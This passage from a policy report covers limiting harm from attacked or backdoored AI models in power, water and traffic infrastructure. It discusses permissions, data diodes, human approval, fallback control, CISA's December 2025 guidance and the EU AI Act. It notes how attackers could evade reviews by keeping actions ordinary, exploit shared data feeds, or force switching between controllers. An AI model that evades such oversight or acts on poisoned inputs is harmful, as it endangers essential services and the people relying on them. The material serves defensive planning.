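No defence of the model stops every attack. Even after adversarial training, the best grid controller lasted less than half of a three-day test, and a backdoored model can pass every acceptance test. Operators therefore also need measures outside the model to limit the harm from successful attacks. Thapa and colleagues call this bounded deployment, in which the operator restricts what an AI system may do, what it connects to and how far the effects of a mistake can spread. They recommend it as the default for high-risk or irreversible actions in infrastructure.

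| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks against physical limits | Outputs that would overload or damage equipment | Harmful outputs within the limits, and errors in the check's own data | Refuses some safe actions |
| Narrow permissions | Large harm from a model the attacker fully controls | Many small actions, and bad advice to staff with wider permissions | The model can do less in an emergency |
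| One-way data transfer | An intruder using the AI's computer to enter the control network | False readings on their way out, and wrong outputs that staff act on | No direct control, and slower repairs |
| Human approval | Errors that a person can recognise in time | Plausible errors and very fast decisions | Staff time and delay |
| Diverse models | Attacks designed for one model | Data or suppliers that the models share | Several models to buy and maintain |
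| Automatic return to conventional control | Harm that would continue after an alarm | Attacks that stay below the threshold | Lost performance after false alarms |

### Checks and permissions

Before equipment carries out an action, a physical check calculates what the action would do, so the check is only as reliable as its data. Rafy's check let through unsafe actions when its records overstated the lines' limits. Xia's check held up much better under attack because it used meters the attacker didn't control, though it also refused some safe requests.

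Forecasts are harder to check because demand of 8,000 megawatts (MW) is physically possible even on a day when the true figure will be 9,000 MW. The operator can instead set a limit, for example by not letting the AI forecast fall more than 4% below a simple forecast based on similar past days. In the earlier example, the attacker lowered the forecast to 8,000 MW and caused a shortage of 760 MW. If the simple forecast is exactly right, the limit raises the false forecast to 8,640 MW. With the 3% reserve, the operator then has 8,899 MW ready, and the shortage shrinks to 101 MW. If the simple forecast is itself 3% too low, the shortage is 368 MW, about half the original.

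A similar upper limit could leave the grid short of power even without an attack. On a record-breaking day, the AI might correctly predict 10,000 MW while the simple forecast says 9,000. Capping the AI's forecast at 4% above the simple one would leave the grid 359 MW short. Since forecasts that are too high mainly cost money, an operator could apply only the lower limit and accept that it will sometimes pay for capacity it doesn't need.

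Narrow permissions limit the harm a compromised model can do even when every check fails. Suppose a model that controls batteries may change their output by at most 20 MW every five minutes. It could still change the output by 240 MW in an hour, so it also needs a limit on the total change. With a total limit of 100 MW, a compromised model could use up a sixth of a 600 MW reserve. Six such models on the same grid could use up all of it if an attacker compromised their shared supplier. Grid operators therefore need to add up the permissions of all the models that could fail together.

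Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a misled model may ignore its instructions. Thapa and colleagues suggest giving some systems read-only access, keeping programs that advise separate from programs that act, and making sure staff can reverse a model's actions. They also propose writing down in advance which conditions a model must never break and how uncertain it may be before it must hand a decision to staff.

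### One-way data transfer

Many AI tools need data from the control network but don't need to send anything back. CISA and its partners recommend that the operational technology (OT) network push data out to these tools without giving them lasting access to the network. Some operators enforce this with a data diode, a link that has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An attacker who takes over an assistant on the business network cannot use that link to reach the control network. This measure is meant to prevent the kind of movement seen in the Binance attack, in which the attackers used an AI tool to reach other employees' systems.

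A data diode doesn't check whether data is true, so if an attacker falsifies a sensor reading, the diode passes it to the model. The model's answer can also reach the control system by another route, for example when an engineer reads a recommendation on an office computer and carries it out in the control room.

A one-way link doesn't work for a model that directly controls equipment, because the model's commands have to reach the equipment. One-way links also prevent a supplier from logging in to repair a fault. CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on the buyer's premises, or at least without a continuous internet connection.

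### When human approval helps

Whether approval is useful depends largely on how long a person has to think.

| Type of decision | Decisions per day | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead schedule for power stations | 1 | Compare forecasts, run a power-flow calculation or ask for a new plan |
| Grid controller acting every five minutes | 288 | Review unusual actions; spending two minutes on every action would take 9.6 hours a day |
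| Mobile-network program acting every 10 milliseconds | 8.64 million | Set limits in advance, and switch the program off |

If an engineer reviewing tomorrow's schedule notices that the demand forecast is 11% below that of similar days, they can spend half an hour checking it with the weather supplier without delaying anything important. But the mobile-network program makes another 1,000 decisions in the ten seconds it takes someone to read an alarm, so a person can meaningfully approve only the program's limits, not its decisions.

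A controller that acts every five minutes is harder to review. Staff could check every action, but someone who approves 288 mostly sensible actions a day may stop looking closely. Reviewing only the unusual actions saves time, but it gives an attacker a reason to keep each action ordinary.

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT without human involvement in the decision. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest requiring a person to step in when triggered by a safety threshold, another sensor's reading or a change in the equipment's state. For example, a model might adjust a pump's speed on its own but need approval to take the pump out of service. This keeps staff involved in the decisions with the largest consequences, although they can still approve a bad one if their screens show the same false readings the model received.

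### Several models and a way back

Using several models helps when an attack that fools one doesn't fool the others, as with the replayed attacks in the nuclear control-room test.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of misleading each of three models, and the operator follows the majority. If the chances are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. That rises to about 5.8% if half of each model's risk comes from a data feed that all three share. Using three models rather than one then lowers the risk by about four percentage points instead of seven. The operator would benefit more from adding a second data feed than from adding a fourth model on the same feed.

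Staff also have to decide what to do when the models disagree, which takes time even when nobody has attacked them.

The system can return to conventional control automatically when people would respond too slowly. The trigger must not depend on the model, because a misled model may give a wrong answer with high confidence. A measured line temperature or water pressure is a better trigger than the model's estimate of its reliability, provided the attacker can't falsify that measurement too.

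Switching back to the AI as soon as its outputs look normal is also risky, because an attacker could make the system alternate between the two controllers. Requiring staff to approve the return would prevent this. The conventional controller also has to perform better than the attacked model, and in the Cologne traffic simulation the fixed-time signal did not.

### Measuring the time to containment

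Researchers usually judge a detector by how many attacks it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Thapa and colleagues propose also measuring how long it takes to contain the problem, starting when the AI first behaves unsafely:

T = *t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act).

The detection stage ends with an alert. The decision stage includes checking the alert, working out what it means, passing it to the right person and getting approval. The action stage includes confirming that the measure worked. Containment can mean isolating the model, switching to a fallback or handing control to someone else, so it may come long before full recovery.

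A more accurate detector can lead to slower containment. In an invented example, detector A is more accurate but reports only that something is abnormal, while detector B identifies the suspicious data feed, which staff have permission to disconnect.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 95% | 85% |
| Time to alert | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Time from alert to containment | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
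| Average attack duration, if missed attacks last 4 hours | 70 minutes | 49 minutes |
| Average attack duration, if missed attacks last 24 hours | 130 minutes | 229 minutes |

If each attack cuts service to 60% until staff contain it, the average resilience loss in the four-hour case is 0.47 hours with A and 0.33 hours with B. An operator who compared only accuracy would have chosen A. Accuracy still matters, because A is better when a missed attack can continue for a day. An operator needs to know both figures and what would end a missed attack.

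False alarms also slow containment. If twelve are waiting ahead of the true alarm and each takes five minutes to check, they add an hour. Missing procedures can add more delay, as when Binance had to devise new ways to revoke the attackers' authorisations during the theft.

The main difficulty in measuring how long an attack lasted is knowing when it began. After a real attack, staff may need weeks to find the first wrong output, and a backdoor may have been in the model for months before it had any effect. An exercise avoids this problem because the organisers know when they introduced the fault. Thapa and colleagues want test environments to include old equipment, operators' actual procedures and limited time to intervene, since a detector that works well in a laboratory may produce alerts that control room staff can't use.

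### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance from CISA and its partners brings many of these measures together under four principles.

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how suppliers can develop it securely.
2. Consider whether and how to use AI in OT, given the alternatives, the data it needs and the supplier's role.
3. Establish governance and assurance, so that people know their responsibilities and test the system properly.
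4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that staff can monitor the AI and the plant can cope when it fails.

Under the second principle, operators should consider whether an established technology would do the job before buying a more complex AI system. The guidance gives the example of a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before recommending AI, the company sets targets, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. An operator that writes down such targets can later tell whether the benefits justify the added risk.

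The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because the models tend to invent plausible but false information. This warning is stronger than their general advice to involve a person. It would rule out letting an assistant decide whether a reactor or a chemical plant is safe to restart, but not using one to find the relevant procedure.

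The guidance calls for fallback mechanisms that return AI-run processes to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should also negotiate the right to disable AI features in the products they buy. Without that right, a utility might have to choose between running a suspect model and switching off the whole device.

Incident plans should cover both attacks on an AI system and ordinary AI failures. Staff need to know how to bypass or replace the system, and the agencies want these steps added to existing safety and incident procedures. A separate AI plan could be hard to find or could contradict the plant's emergency instructions.

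The guidance is voluntary and lets operators set their own thresholds. That flexibility makes sense for a document that covers both dams and traffic systems. But Thapa and colleagues warn that high-level principles often fail to become procedures that staff can carry out, such as quarantining a model while the plant keeps running. Two utilities could both say they follow the guidance even if only one had ever practised switching its AI off.

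### What EU law will require

The main binding rule on attacks against AI is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The article also includes backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

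As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into certain regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Infrastructure systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private utility that installs a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 15.

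One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by the timeline's October 2026 update, and it concerned suppliers' quality management. Until the others are ready, suppliers have little official help in deciding what an "appropriate" level of robustness is.

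High-risk AI systems that meet the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 security law for digital products, count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This rule comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, and the 2026 law also wrote it into the AI Act. It spares suppliers duplicate paperwork, but whether it protects a model against adversarial inputs will depend on how thoroughly suppliers and assessors cover such attacks under the Cyber Resilience Act.

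### Which infrastructure AI counts as high-risk

The Act treats an infrastructure model as high-risk only if it is a safety component used in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The 2026 law defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or one whose failure would endanger them. A tool used solely to improve performance or efficiency counts only if its failure would be dangerous.

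The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this narrowly. The component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the company using it must be one that its national government has officially identified as critical. The same product can therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another. The table gives some of the draft's examples. Those for electricity come from *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

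| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Finding anomalies in data on load, grid stability or shutdowns | Forecasting demand to optimise the grid, when other systems handle safety |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |
| Water and gas | Measuring water pressure | Predicting gas pipeline maintenance, when safety systems work independently |
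| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |

Under this reading, the Cologne traffic controller could be high-risk, but the Swiss demand forecasters probably would not be, even though false inputs to them led to load shedding in simulations. AI used solely for cybersecurity is also excluded, which would leave out many of the intrusion detectors that researchers have deceived. The draft mainly addresses physical harm to people and property, whereas a resilience curve measures loss of service, and an attack can cut off thousands of customers without damaging any equipment.

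A lawyer could argue that a forecaster is a safety component if its failure could cause a long power cut, because a long power cut endangers health, for example for people who depend on medical equipment at home. The draft guidelines came out in May 2026, two months before the new definition became law, so the final version may settle this differently. The guidelines aren't binding. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, expected the final version by the end of 2026.

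The Commission also wants assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, which is reasonable because a good backup makes a model less dangerous. But a documented backup may no longer work, or staff may have forgotten how to use it. If the backup helps exempt the model from the Act, someone still needs to test it.

### Power-sector rules and national guidance

Electricity companies already have binding rules that limit the damage from a misled model, although most don't mention AI. The clearest example is the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep running after losing any single major component, such as its largest generator. This gives the grid some protection whether a storm, a faulty relay or an attacked model causes the loss. The rule is part of the EU's 2017 guideline on running transmission systems, and North American operators have similar requirements.

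North America's mandatory security standards for the main power grid, called CIP, are more specific. One requires control centres to protect the real-time data they exchange with each other. Another requires operators of the more important systems to verify the source of new software and check that nobody has altered it. These rules make it harder to falsify some readings or replace a model file. They don't protect a commercial weather feed in the same way, and a verified file can still contain a backdoor added before the supplier signed it.

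The EU's 2024 code on cybersecurity for cross-border electricity requires regular risk assessments. Operators could include their AI components in these without waiting for the AI Act.

Newer guidance specific to AI remains mostly voluntary. In March 2026, agencies from eight countries issued supply-chain advice that gives buyers questions to ask but doesn't oblige suppliers to answer. Britain's code of practice on AI security, which CISA and its partners list as a resource, is also voluntary. CISA and its partners also note that international AI standards mostly address office computing, so an operator may find little in them about a model that must respond within a fraction of a second.

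### The cases for and against stricter duties

The best argument for stricter duties is that an operator doesn't bear all the costs of its own failure. Suppose better safeguards cost a utility €1 million a year and remove a 1% yearly chance of an attack that would cost the utility €20 million and its customers €300 million. The utility would save an average of €200,000 a year, which is less than the safeguards cost, so it has no financial reason to buy them. The utility and its customers together would save an average of €3.2 million a year. Voluntary guidance doesn't change the utility's calculation. The gap between the operator's losses and the total losses is larger when many operators share a supplier and could fail together.

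The calculation depends heavily on how likely an attack is. If the chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, the total saving falls to €320,000 and the safeguards cost more than they save. Confirmed attacks on AI components are rare, but hackers have already changed the water pressure in some American towns without any known attack on a model. A small water utility with €1 million to spend would probably do more good by securing its controllers.

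Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. The EU itself acknowledged that late standards had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Costly rules could also lead infrastructure operators to keep older tools that forecast less accurately or find faults more slowly, which would harm resilience too.

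These objections are strongest against a duty to prove that a model resists attack. Researchers keep finding attacks that defeat earlier defences, and regulators don't yet have an agreed test. A supplier could spend a lot of money on documents that are of little use in predicting how its model would perform against a new attack.

These arguments are weaker against duties to keep logs, limit permissions and practise switching to the fallback. Such duties cost less, and they also help when a model fails by accident, so their value doesn't depend on uncertain estimates of how often attacks will happen. A regulator could apply them to any automated system whose failure would interrupt an essential service, including the demand-forecasting systems that the draft guidelines leave out. Small utilities might still need money or shared staff to run the exercises, and regulators would have to keep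 the results confidential, because a list of operators that take hours to contain a fault would help an attacker.
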